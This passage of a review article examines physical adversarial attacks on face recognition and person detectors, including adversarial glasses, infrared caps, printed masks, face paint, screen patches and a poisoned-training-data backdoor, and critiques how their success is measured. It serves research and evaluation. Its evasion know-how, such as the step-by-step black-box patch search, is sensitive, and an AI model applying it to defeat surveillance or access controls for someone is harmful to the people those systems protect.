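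Four of the ten then posed with their heads turned or tilted and under different lights. The attack weakened as the head leaned back and the sticker took up less of the picture. Komkov and Petiushko believe the attack tolerates any rotation that keeps the sticker visible, but they call their test set "crucially small". The same photographs also lowered the similarity scores of other face recognition models, though by less.

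### Infrared light under the peak of a cap

Many cameras record near-infrared light, which people cannot see, as pale purple. In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) mounted three small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap, pointing at the wearer's face.

In the dodging attack, the lamps flooded the face with light until the software could no longer locate the eyes, nose and mouth, so the recognition network received no face to compare. The paper reports a 100% success rate, based on one five-second video of one experimenter turning his head.

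Impersonation took more work. The program described each spot of light by its position, size and brightness, and searched for a combination that would bring the wearer's face vector close to the target's. The attacked model was FaceNet, which in this test reported a match when the distance between two vectors was below 1.242. The experimenter then adjusted the lamps by hand while a screen displayed the current distance. With up to ten minutes of tuning for each target, FaceNet matched him to all four people he tried to impersonate. Zhou and colleagues had drawn these four at random, but only from people whose distance from him was below 1.4, so their face vectors were already fairly similar to his.

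The abstract's success rate of "over 70%" comes from a computer search, not from tests with people wearing the cap. The researchers photographed three would-be attackers and had a program search for light spots that would make them match faces in a large public collection. For targets at a distance of 1.242 to 1.4, it found a solution in 73% to 76% of cases. The share fell to about 47% for distances up to 1.55, and to between 14% and 19% for distances up to 1.7. On average, the spots reduced the distance by 0.23, which is enough to bring a distance of 1.40 below the threshold, but not one of 1.60.

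Zhou and colleagues kept the number of volunteers small for safety. They estimated that the lamps could expose the skin to about 2,100 watts per square metre, roughly 50% more than sunlight. The experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure. They also note that software can easily detect the purple spots.

### One mask for thirty people

The 2016 glasses, the hat stickers and the infrared spots were each made for a particular wearer. A pattern sold in a shop would have to work for any buyer. In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues computed a single pattern for a fabric face mask from 500 photographs of 100 people. In each round, the program fitted the mask to a three-dimensional reconstruction of each face, so that the print followed the nose and cheeks. It then adjusted the pattern to lower the similarity between the masked face and that person's stored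 vector.

They then recruited 15 men and 15 women whose faces they had not used to compute the pattern. Each participant walked down a long corridor towards a network camera seven times, each time with a different face covering or none. The system ran ArcFace, the model for which they had computed the pattern. To make the system harder to fool, they stored each participant's face both with and without an ordinary mask.

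| Face covering | Frames with the right name |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Standard blue mask | 53.04% |
| Mask with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% |

Comparisons with the controls indicate that covering the mouth and nose lowers recognition by about 20 percentage points. Printing another person's features on the mask lowers it by roughly another 25, and the computed pattern removes most of what remains. The adversarial print looks like the lower half of a face.

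The researchers also counted how many people the system identified, meaning that it gave the right name in at least 7 of any 10 successive frames. It identified only one of the 30 participants when they wore the adversarial fabric mask, which the paper gives as 3.34%. With every other mask, it identified at least 25, or 83.34%.

The system missed wearers of masks with printed faces in about 70% of frames but still identified at least 25 of the 30. For example, if a walk lasts 25 frames and the software names the person correctly only in the last seven, when they are closest to the camera, it has missed them in 72% of frames even though it has identified them.

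Among the experiments on research models, the mask test by Zolfi and colleagues is the strongest evidence that an accessory could work for people in general, because it used recruited wearers, the same pattern for all of them and several controls. The mask had a similar effect when the researchers ran the same footage through other models, but most of these were closely related to the model it was made for, and all had the same basic architecture.

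They also found a simple defence, which is to have software draw a standard blue mask over any mask in the image before it reaches the recognition network. In the corridor footage, this raised the share of frames in which the network correctly identified the wearer from 5.72% to 57.3%, slightly higher than for people wearing a real blue mask. Changing the colours of the print would not defeat this defence, since the drawn mask covers them, so an attacker would have to stop the software from finding the mask.

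### Ordinary glasses and a poisoned model

Ordinary glasses with no computed pattern can defeat face recognition if an attacker has tampered with the model's training data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes such an attack, in which the "physical key" is a pair of reading glasses from a shop. In a hypothetical case, an attacker slips photographs of various people in purple reading glasses into the training data for an office's door system and labels them all as the director. The trained model associates the glasses with the director, so the system may open the door to anyone who wears them.

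This attacker needs a way to add the false photographs to the training data, but needs no knowledge of the model or the rest of that data. The same glasses would not fool a system trained on clean data, so their success is evidence about the security of the training data and should not be counted as evidence that a wearable pattern can fool such a system.

### Black-box patches and face paint

Recent work has moved towards black-box attacks. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a grey forehead patch using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned. The program starts with a blank patch and works as follows:

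1. Generate 32 random soft-edged blobs.
2. Add each blob to a separate copy of the current patch, mirrored so that the patch stays symmetrical.
3. Paste each copy onto photographs of one person and ask the model for the similarity to that person's other photographs.
4. Keep the copy with the lowest similarity and start again.

The method needs about 10,000 queries. A commercial service that accepts three a second would take just under an hour to answer them.

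Ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, for 60 seconds at a time. The researchers counted a frame as a success if the model rated the wearer's face as more similar to somebody's photo in a public collection than to the wearer's own reference photos. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which was not used to make the patch, misidentified the wearer in 92% to 99%.

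FaceNet is also much easier than ArcFace to mislead by covering the forehead. In digital tests, a picture of another person's forehead succeeded 68% of the time against FaceNet and 6% against ArcFace, compared with 86% and 81% for the computed patch. The physical test had no such control, so covering the forehead probably explains much of the high figures for FaceNet. The patch lost almost all its effect without the strip just above the eyebrows, which is consistent with the eyebrow-like patterns on the hat stickers.

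Paint requires no printer and no accessory. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, limited their patterns to stripes and chevrons that a person can paint on in five to ten minutes. The program adjusts only the width, angle and colours, and searches for one design that works on all faces. Twenty participants of varied ethnic backgrounds sat for 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, unpainted and with three different patterns. The researchers then measured how accurately ten research models recognised that photographs showed the same person. Five of the models and the average for all ten are shown here:

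| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Computed chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Average of ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The paint prevents FaceNet from recognising the wearer about half the time, but hardly ever works against IResNet18. On average, a protester wearing chevrons would still be recognised in four out of five comparisons. Borsukiewicz and colleagues had expected the chevrons to work much better, because the same design had reduced average accuracy to 26% on photographs where an image generator had added the paint. They tested the paint on people in good light and with high image quality, which made recognition easier than it would be on a street.

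FaceNet, which dates from 2015, was a target in the infrared, forehead and face-paint studies. Results against it are weak evidence about newer models. In the face-paint study, all three transformer-based models kept an accuracy above 90%.

### Tests on commercial systems

Far fewer studies have tried to fool commercial systems than research models.

Sharif and colleagues made an early attempt in 2016 on Face++, a commercial online service. They uploaded photographs of ten people, from which the service built a recognition model that they could query but not inspect. For each image, it returned the three most probable names with a confidence value for each. The program tried 25 pairs of glasses at a time, moved each design towards the best ones so far, and minimised

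rank of target × (highest confidence / target's confidence)

If the target comes third with a confidence of 20 and the leading name has 60, the value is 3 × 60/20, or 9. It falls to 1 when the target comes first. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after 25 to 134 queries on average. But the researchers only pasted the glasses onto images and never printed them. Randomly coloured glasses had been enough to dodge recognition in several images, so a successful dodge of this service would have been weak evidence that a computed pattern was responsible.

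A physical test on a commercial camera came a decade later. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed adversarial patterns on a smartphone, which the wearer holds in front of the mouth. They computed each pattern for one person against three research models at once and relied on transfer to the camera, whose make they do not name. Five volunteers, three women and two men, each tried five patterns five times, which comes to 125 trials for each method:

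| Pattern on the phone | Success against the camera |
|---|---|
| Three earlier methods | 24% to 28% |
| New method without smoothing | 48% |
| New method with smoothing | 56% |

The smoothed patterns did better on the camera and on both of the other systems the researchers tried, although the researchers argue that a screen makes the smoothness penalty unnecessary because nothing has to be printed. They report that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, but give no figures for these controls.

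One of the earlier methods, by Zolfi and colleagues, reached 28%. That figure doesn't measure how well their fabric mask works, because the mask covers far more of the face than a phone does. Still, every pattern Leonenkova and colleagues tried failed in a large share of trials, and a person who has to hold up a phone at every camera would soon attract attention.

They also measured similarity scores from Face++. The scores averaged 0.755 and 0.777 with the new patterns, compared with 0.784 to 0.804 with the earlier methods. The paper does not report the score without a pattern or the service's threshold, so it is impossible to tell from these scores whether Face++ would have failed to recognise anyone.

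In the face-paint study, several participants told the researchers that Face ID, the iPhone's face unlocking system, would not open their phones while they were wearing an adversarial pattern. These reports are anecdotal, and nobody counted the attempts or repeated them with random paint. Apple can set Face ID to reject doubtful faces because the owner can type in a passcode instead, whereas a police force searching for a wanted person may prefer a looser threshold for a match.

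### Liveness checks

Many access-control systems also run a liveness check, which may use depth, infrared light or movement to test whether the camera is facing a live person rather than a photograph, screen or mask. The recognition pipelines in the glasses, hat and fabric-mask experiments had no such check. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test the camera maker's own defences.

An impersonator wearing adversarial glasses must be recognized as the target and also pass any liveness check. If the glasses produced the target's name in 88% of attempts and half of those attempts passed the liveness check, only 44% of all attempts would succeed. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity from face recognition, describes detection by liveness checks and reduced effectiveness against commercial systems as main weaknesses of flat accessories.

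An attack can be designed to pass the anti-spoofing check. The survey describes AT3D, a 2023 method that prints a patterned three-dimensional surface to be worn on the face. The surface has the depth of real facial features, which a paper sticker lacks. In physical tests, it got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile phones and two access control systems. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that AT3D requires specialised printing and a precise fit. Other researchers project patterns onto the face with visible light, which leaves the face uncovered but requires a projector and controlled lighting.

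Dodging, unlike impersonation, can succeed even when the wearer fails a liveness check, because the system still doesn't recognise them. This helps little at a staffed border gate, where an officer will come over to look. Street cameras have no way to make passers-by turn their heads or come closer, so liveness checks are probably a smaller obstacle there. Wei, Yu and Zhao find that the field still lacks standard tests that combine multi-angle video, colour, infrared and depth cameras, and liveness checks in varied surroundings.

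## Why success in digital images does not establish success on camera

Albert and colleagues based their critique on seven papers on physical attacks against vision systems, all tested with people in front of the camera, and left out attacks on objects such as stop signs. They paid particular attention to papers with wide press coverage, whether or not a journal or conference had published them, so the seven are among the best-known studies and not a representative sample of the field. The attacks are the cardboard patch by Thys and colleagues, the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues, the sweatshirts by Wu and colleagues, the printed eyeglass frames, the hat stickers, the infrared cap, and the ordinary reading glasses that act as a key to a poisoned model.

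Albert and colleagues look only at how the researchers tested the objects physically and whether those tests support general claims. They neither check nor dispute the digital results in these papers. Their first criticism is that physical tests are still needed, however many digital trials are run and however varied the images.

Albert and colleagues' main example is a brief test with printed patches, from which Thys and colleagues concluded that the patches "work quite well in hiding persons from object detectors" and that security systems with similar detectors might be vulnerable. Albert and colleagues object that the paper does not make clear who held the patch or how the test was controlled, so nobody can evaluate or repeat it. They are right about "quite well", since the paper gives no number to support it. However, the paper claims only that security systems might be vulnerable, and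 the digital results give some support for that. Albert and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues with pointing out the gap between digital and camera results themselves. For instance, the success rate of the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues fell from 74% in digital tests to 57% on camera.

A study with "physical" in its title may not have used a camera. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested patches on eleven models entirely in software. They state that they printed nothing and that "physical" refers to the kind of attack they have in mind.

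### Where a pattern loses strength

Biton and colleagues compared pasted and printed versions of the same patches on a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. The table gives the detectors' confidence that the object was there, first averaged over all objects and two detectors, then for two objects with one detector, YOLOv3:

| | No patch | Pasted patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
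| Average | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

On average, the printed patches lowered the detector's confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital ones did, and the detector was more confident about the potted plant with a printed patch than without a patch. The camera stood half a metre away and nothing moved, so distance and pose cannot explain the loss, which leaves the printer, the light and the camera as possible causes. However, Biton and colleagues used two published attacks at their default settings, and a patch tuned to the printer might have lost less of its effect.

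Distance and angle weaken the pattern further. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a test with 30 printed patches and 540 frames from an iPhone 16 Pro. The detector recovered as the camera moved back to 9 m, with average precision rising from 60% to 85%. The patches were strongest within about 30 degrees of straight on. Shrestha and colleagues found a steeper decline with distance in simulated overhead views of their roof decals, which they tested against a model that labels every pixel of an image. The success rate was 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 m and 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. It varied less with lighting, from 10.8% to 17.4% across morning, midday and evening.

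The pattern can also become less effective when the wearer sits down or a phone processes its images differently. Switching to a different detection model may weaken it most. The patch by Thys and colleagues cut average precision to 25% on the model it was designed to fool, but in digital tests by Bagley and colleagues, it left YOLOv5x at 81%. A patch of random noise left YOLOv5x at 88%, so the computed pattern itself accounted for only about 8 points of the drop.

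Liang and colleagues came across the same problem with real clothes. Their test images included 41 photographs of people in shirts with adversarial patterns that other researchers had computed against older detectors. Each of the eleven models detected the person in at least 95% of these images, and Liang and colleagues treated the photographs as ordinary pictures. Two recent YOLO detectors were still vulnerable to new patches computed for each model, and missed everyone in this group when those patches were pasted on.

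### Success rates that cannot be compared

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) lists the measures that different studies use, including attack success rate, the fall in a detector's recall, and the fall in cosine similarity between two faces. There is no general way to convert one of these measures into another. Even two attack success rates may not be comparable, because they are often calculated differently.

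In a hypothetical test with 100 photographs, a detector misses 5 people with no patch, 15 with a plain grey patch on each body, and 49 with the adversarial patch. Each larger group of missed people includes the smaller ones.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| All misses with the adversarial patch | 49 of 100, or 49% |
| Only people found without a patch | 44 of 95, or 46% |
| Only people found with the grey patch | 34 of 85, or 40% |
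| Adversarial misses minus grey misses | 34 percentage points |

Liang and colleagues use the third calculation to avoid crediting the pattern with people the detector would have missed behind any square of that size. The correction can be large. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests on simulated vehicles, an uncomputed decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors. Against the detector FCOS, the computed decal succeeded 5.3% of the time and the uncomputed one 4.9%.

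The confidence threshold can change the result even more. Liang and colleagues tested one patch on the same photographs against Grounding DINO Tiny, a detector that looks for whatever object the user names in text. The patch succeeded 4.5% of the time at a threshold of 0.1, 63.6% at 0.3 and 81.2% at 0.4. In many successes, the score also falls only just below the threshold. Shrestha and colleagues show examples of vehicles that a detector missed after their scores fell to between 0.42 and 0.49. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would have found all of them.

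The success rate also depends on the required overlap, as it did for AdvTexture. Qwen3-VL-2B is a small vision-language model that writes the coordinates of its boxes as text. When Liang and colleagues raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, the success rate against this model rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. The model drew a box in every image, but at 0.9 even a slightly oversized box counts as a successful attack.

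Liang and colleagues therefore separate attacks that leave no box from attacks that leave a box in the wrong place. On photographs like those used to compute the patch, another vision-language model, InternVL3-2B, drew no box in 56.7% of cases and a misplaced box in 1.0%. On street photographs taken from a car, it drew no box in 4.6% of cases and a misplaced box in 29.5%. Some of these "misplaced" boxes may still be on the person, because the category includes any box with an overlap below 0.5 that does not sit on the patch. With such models, the wording of the request also affects the result. One patch succeeded against MiniCPM-V 4.6 between 9.2% and 42.7% of the time, depending on which of four similar sentences asked the model to find the person.

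Physical tests also differ in what they count as success. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors on cameras mounted 3 m and 5 m above the ground, counts an attack as successful if the detector names the wrong category, has a confidence of 0.5 or less, or draws a box with an overlap of 0.5 or less. For full success, Wu and colleagues required that no box remain on the person. They also chose a separate threshold for each detector, usually the one that best balanced precision and recall on ordinary photographs. A confident box around 40% of a person's body would be a full success in the first study and a partial success in the second.

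### Cardboard people and a screen

Bagley and colleagues object to per-frame success rates for another reason. A person never walks past a camera in exactly the same way twice, so two patches never get the same test. The researchers replaced the wearers with six life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, and the printed patches with a flat screen in front of each cut-out. This let them show each patch at exactly the same size, angle and position in a laboratory with controlled lighting.

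The researchers moved the camera from 2 to 9 m away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees up or down. They took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores. A black screen and a screen of random noise served as controls. The controls were necessary because the detector also gave the cut-outs lower scores at long distances when no adversarial patch was showing. A low score at 9 m is therefore weak evidence that a patch works unless the score for the black screen is higher.

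Even under these conditions the results were erratic. In a number of cases the attack showed large spikes instead of fading steadily with distance. Bagley and colleagues had expected it to be strongest straight on and to fade evenly towards both sides, but the results only roughly matched this, and some patches still worked at extreme angles. They suspect the imaging process and the ambient light. If results vary this much with a cardboard figure in a laboratory, a handful of successful frames from a corridor is very weak evidence.

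The set-up is easier to control because it leaves out some real-world conditions. A screen gives off its own light and needs no ink, so the test skips the printing that greatly weakened Biton and colleagues' patches. The cardboard also does not bend or breathe as a person does. When the researchers tried two of the patches on real people, both worked in some frames but failed in most positions and rotations. The researchers could not compare the scores directly with those from the cardboard tests because the two sets of poses only roughly matched.

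These experiments all used YOLOv2, the detector for which the team had computed the patches. In digital tests, the patches had also done well against some other detectors, and one cut the average precision of YOLOv5n from 100% to 27%. The team tested the cut-outs on other detectors too but gave no figures, writing only that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Albert and colleagues point out that an unsuccessful attack may be impossible to publish. If other teams also leave out their failures, the published results make physical attacks look more effective than they are.

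### Patches in reconstructed scenes

*AdvScene* tries to combine the realism of photographs with the control of a simulation. The method has four steps:

1. Photograph a real object from many sides, without a patch.
2. Build a three-dimensional model of the scene out of many small, partly transparent blobs.
3. Compute a patch for one view of the object and attach it to the object's surface in the model.
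4. Render the scene from any chosen position and run the target model on the images.

Each patch had to make an image classifier give a particular wrong label. To check the method, the researchers also printed each patch, stuck it on the real object and photographed it. They used three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each. They then rendered the 3D model of each object from the same camera positions. For comparison, they warped the flat patch to suit each view and pasted it into the image, as most digital tests do.

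The paper reports 99.30% consistency with the physical photographs for the reconstructed scenes and 93.54% for the pasted patches. These figures are easily misread. They do not mean that the methods agreed with the camera on that share of the photographs. The formula is

consistency = 1 − |success rate in the digital test − success rate on camera|

The real patches succeeded 45.26% of the time and the reconstructed ones 45.96%, which gives 99.30%. A method could score 100% and still be wrong about every single photograph, provided that its false successes and false failures were equal in number. The breakdown by distance and angle is more informative:

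| Camera position | Real patch | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m, 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more, 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
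| All positions | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The pasted patches' overall success rate is within 7 percentage points of the real patches' rate, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Close to the object and at a steep angle, the pasted patch succeeded in about six images out of ten, while the real one almost never did. The researchers attribute this to the pasted patch keeping too much of its front-on appearance. That cannot fully explain the errors, because from 1 to 3 m away the real patch did better at steep angles than in any other distance and angle group in the table. The mix of objects may also differ between groups.

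Reconstruction is much more accurate than simple pasting up to 3 m. Beyond that, it is less accurate than pasting and overestimates the real success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. A camera 5 m above a pavement, like the outdoor ones in *AdvSerial*, is never within 3 m of the print on a pedestrian's chest, so reconstruction would be at its least accurate for all of that camera's footage.

The method also assumes a flat patch on a rigid surface, so it cannot yet test a T-shirt that changes shape as its wearer walks. The researchers did not check any rendered person, or any detector, against a real camera. Their result is good evidence that pasting can produce large errors at particular angles, but it does not show how large the error is for clothing.

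### When the strongest digital attack is not the strongest in print

Digital tests can get the ranking of attacks wrong, as well as their success rates. Xu and colleagues found that a stronger smoothness penalty made their pattern less effective in digital images but more effective on cloth. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals on a much larger scale in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They studied software that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot, and attacks that add faint noise to the bubble before the ballot is printed. They printed and scanned 144,000 examples, covering six attacks at six strengths on four models.

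The l∞ attack limits the largest change to any pixel, the l₁ attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, and the l₂ attack limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table gives the share of bubbles that each model still read correctly at attack strengths that a panel of election security experts judged imperceptible, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

| Model | l∞ digital | l₁ digital | l₂ digital | l∞ printed | l₁ printed | l₂ printed |
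|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 70.8% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 49.9% | 49.8% | 54.0% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| SVM | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 55.2% |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that l₂ and l∞ are the most effective attacks in digital form, while l₁ is the most effective in print on three models out of four. Only VGG-16 shows a clear reversal, because the l₂ and l∞ attacks on it were perfect in digital form but nearly useless in print, where l₁ overtook them. On CaiT, l₁ and l₂ differ by two bubbles in a thousand. On ResNet-20, all three attacks were perfect in digital form, but none was very effective in print.

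The more striking result is the failure of the l₂ attack on ResNet-20, where accuracy rose from 0% to 98.9%. Part of this rise may be due to the neural network that Kamal and colleagues used to remove printing noise from the scans, since it may also have removed some of the adversarial noise. The noise on a ballot also has to be too faint to see, whereas a shirt can carry strong colours that survive printing better. On the other hand, scanning a flat page, with no distance, angle or movement, is about as easy for an attack as a physical test can be.

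*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a second case in which the patch that did better in digital tests did worse in print. Woo and Lee compared patches on a car's roof with patches on the ground around the car, filming from about 40 m up. In digital tests, the patches around the car reduced the detector's object score by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for the roof patch. In print, with a stationary car in sunlight, the roof patch reduced the score by 75% and 71% in two comparisons, while the patches around the car reduced it by 57% and 25%.

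The two tests used different measures, though. In the digital test, Woo and Lee could compare each image with and without the patch, so they averaged the percentage reductions. No two aerial frames match exactly, so for the physical test they divided the average score with the patch by the average score without it. If scores of 0.9 and 0.3 fall to 0.45 and 0.03, the first method gives an average reduction of 70%, while the second gives a ratio of 40%, or a reduction of 60%. A difference of that size between the methods could not explain the physical result, but it makes the digital ranking less certain. The roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital test when measured by average precision, which was 6.0% against 7.5%. Whether printing reversed the order therefore depends on which digital measure is used.

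### What digital tests can settle

The obvious reply to Albert and colleagues is that physical tests are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. *AdvScene* argues this and adds that some would be unsafe on a public road. Its researchers rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 scenes, more than 200,000 in all, too many to photograph one at a time. Software can also show a model the same image twice with only the pattern changed, which no outdoor test can do.

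A physical test can also be too small to settle anything. The limit of 13.3% on the success rate of Shrestha and colleagues' printed decals, just above the simulated rate, rests on 21 usable photographs without a success. It is the value of p, at the usual 95% level, that solves

(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05

Three more failures would have brought the limit below the simulated rate. But the 21 photographs show only seven poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35%, and the test can hardly distinguish a useless decal from a fairly good one.

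Digital tests are good for showing that a model has a weakness, and that the pattern is responsible rather than the area it covers. Liang and colleagues used grey patches to show this for vision-language models, which nobody had tested in this way on the same scale as detectors. Digital tests can also cover every threshold, which would be more useful to a camera operator than a single success rate, and compare ways of computing a pattern. *AdvScene* found that patches computed without random rotations and changes of scale almost never worked away from the original view. It also found that a penalty on unprintable colours makes little difference, but this finding deserves less weight because the patches were rendered in their digital colours and never printed.

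A digital success rate is not always an upper limit on success on camera, although Kamal and colleagues describe the digital setting as the attacker's best case. In *AdvScene*, real patches seen straight on from less than a metre did better than digitally pasted ones, 62.6% against 50.0%.

Digital rankings carry over to the camera more often than the reversals suggest. Bagley and colleagues' superpixel patches, for instance, mostly still outperformed the older patch when placed in front of the cut-outs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the defences that did well in digital tests generally did well against printed patches too. One exception was PAD, which fell behind many of the others on camera because it tended to mistake people for patches. A laboratory with twenty shirt designs could reasonably use digital tests to choose a few to print, but it would have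 to film those to find out how often any of them works.

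## What a few wearers can and cannot show

Filming a shirt on one person shows how often it works for that person. Whether it would work for anyone else is a separate matter, and Albert and colleagues found that most studies had little evidence on it. They counted the people who wore the objects in each of their seven papers and noted what the papers reported about them:

| Object | Wearers | Reported characteristics |
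|---|---|---|
| Cardboard patch | unknown | none |
| Infrared cap | 1 | none |
| Hat stickers | 10 | age, gender |
| T-shirt | 5 | gender |
| Sweatshirts | 1 | none |
| Printed eyeglass frames | 3 | age, gender, race |
| Reading glasses with a poisoned model | 5 | none |

The six known figures add up to 25 people. That total overstates how widely the researchers tested any one pattern, because they made each hat sticker and each pair of printed frames for a particular person. The ten hat wearers tested ten different stickers, so their results are evidence about the method of making stickers, but not about whether any one sticker would work on a second person.

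Albert and colleagues found little diversity among the wearers. When a paper left it unclear who the wearers were, the team asked its authors. Researchers had often used a convenience sample, testing the objects on themselves, friends or colleagues. The clothing tests rarely varied the wearers' height, weight or way of wearing the clothes.

Albert and colleagues object that readers "do not even know whether the characteristics of the test population matter". They do not claim that the attacks fail for other groups. A study with one wearer cannot measure differences between wearers, however many rooms and camera angles it covers. Albert and colleagues recommend that tests include the people whom surveillance affects most, such as Black people and other people of colour, trans and non-binary people, and sex workers. They also recommend varying height, weight, body shape, mobility and eyesight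 where these are relevant.

### How the wearer's body could change a result

Results with the 2016 glasses differed sharply between their three wearers, but the researchers did not establish whether face shape was the reason.

Sex appears to matter less, at least for one attack. In digital tests, Zolfi and colleagues computed one face mask from men's faces and another from women's. Without a mask, the cosine similarity between a face and the same person's stored vector averages about 0.7. The men's mask lowered it to 0.097 on women, and the women's mask lowered it to 0.145 on men. A mask computed from both sexes lowered it to about 0.1. These are averages, so the masks could still work badly on a few people. The women's mask also looked like a man's face, which the researchers suggest, but did not test, may reflect a bias in the recognition models.

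The effect of skin tone is still mostly conjecture. Albert and colleagues write that one could theorise how an attack might interact with skin colour or texture, but they did not measure any effect. Several mechanisms are plausible. A camera that brightens the picture to suit a dark face also brightens the printed glasses on it, which could wash out their colours. Face paint contrasts more with some skin tones than with others. Infrared lamps under a cap rely on light reflected from the skin, but melanin absorbs less near-infrared than visible light, so skin tones may differ less in infrared than they do to the eye. A shirt's print covers cloth, so any effect of skin tone would have to come from the camera's exposure or from a detector that already finds some people less reliably than others.

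There is better, though indirect, evidence that the wearer's body size matters. Wu and colleagues found that larger versions of their sweatshirt pattern worked better than smaller ones. A shirt's printed pattern stays the same size whoever wears it, but many digital tests scale the patch to the person. They set its side to one fifth of the diagonal of the person's box, as Zhang and colleagues did for their standard patch. For a person 1.60 m tall whose box is 0.50 m wide, the diagonal is 1.68 m and the patch is 34 cm across. For someone 1.95 m tall with a box 0.70 m wide, the same rule gives 41 cm. If both people wear a 34 cm print, the larger person's print is about a fifth smaller than the rule requires. Digital tests that rescale the patch for each person would not show this difference.

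Fit changes where the pattern sits on the body. In digital tests, Zhang and colleagues shifted the texture on a rendered person and found that the detector recovered some of its accuracy, especially if they had computed the texture without such shifts. They relate this to the different body shapes of real wearers. But they did not vary the rendered body, so the effect of body shape is only an inference from the effect of shifting the texture.

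None of the seven papers compares wearers by how they walk, although stride and arm movements affect how a shirt creases and how often an arm crosses the print. The closest measurements are of posture. The T-shirt by Xu and colleagues worked about half as often on people who sat as on people who ran in place. A wheelchair user would presumably get a result closer to the seated one, which is a reason to include people with different mobility in the tests.

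### From the wearers to everyone else

Suppose a garment works for everyone who tries it. To calculate what this implies about other people, we need a rule for deciding whether it worked for a person overall. In the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, for example, a mask worked for a wearer if the system never identified them during the walk.

We also have to assume that the researchers drew the wearers at random from the population they want to describe. The lower limit of the usual two-sided 95% interval is then the value of p that solves

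pⁿ = 0.025

where n is the number of wearers and p is the share of people for whom the garment works. If it worked for only 29% of people, three random wearers would all succeed about 2.5% of the time, since 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 is roughly 0.025. Three successes out of three therefore leave any share from 29% to 100% open.

The right-hand column below gives the chance that a random sample includes nobody from a group that makes up a fifth of the population.

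| Wearers, all successful | Lower limit on the share of people | Chance of missing a group of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 29% | 51% |
| 5 | 48% | 33% |
| 10 | 69% | 11% |
| 30 | 88% | 0.1% |

These limits use 2.5% because a two-sided interval leaves that much on each side. The 13.3% limit for the printed roof decals was one-sided, so it put the whole 5% on one side. A one-sided limit for three wearers would be 37% instead of 29%.

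A single failure lowers the limit considerably in a small sample. Two successes out of three give a lower limit of 9%, nine out of ten give 55%, and 29 out of 30 give 83%. Even with no failures, researchers would need 72 wearers to show that a garment works for at least 95% of people, and 368 to show that it works for at least 99%.

The arithmetic does not correct for a biased sample. If a pair of glasses works for everyone except a group that makes up 20% of the population, the true share is 80%. A laboratory with nobody from that group could test 30 colleagues, find that the glasses work for all of them, and calculate a lower limit of 88%. A larger convenience sample would make the estimate look more precise without removing the bias. With 300 such colleagues, the lower limit would rise to nearly 99%.

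Adding one person from an untested group may therefore reveal an unexpected failure, but if the garment works for that person, the lower limit on its success rate for that group is still only 2.5%. Thirty wearers divided equally between three ranges of skin tone would give a limit of 69% for each range, even with no failures. The recommendation to recruit more widely is sound, but a study with two or three people from each group still cannot show that the garment reliably protects any of those groups.

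### A thousand frames of five people

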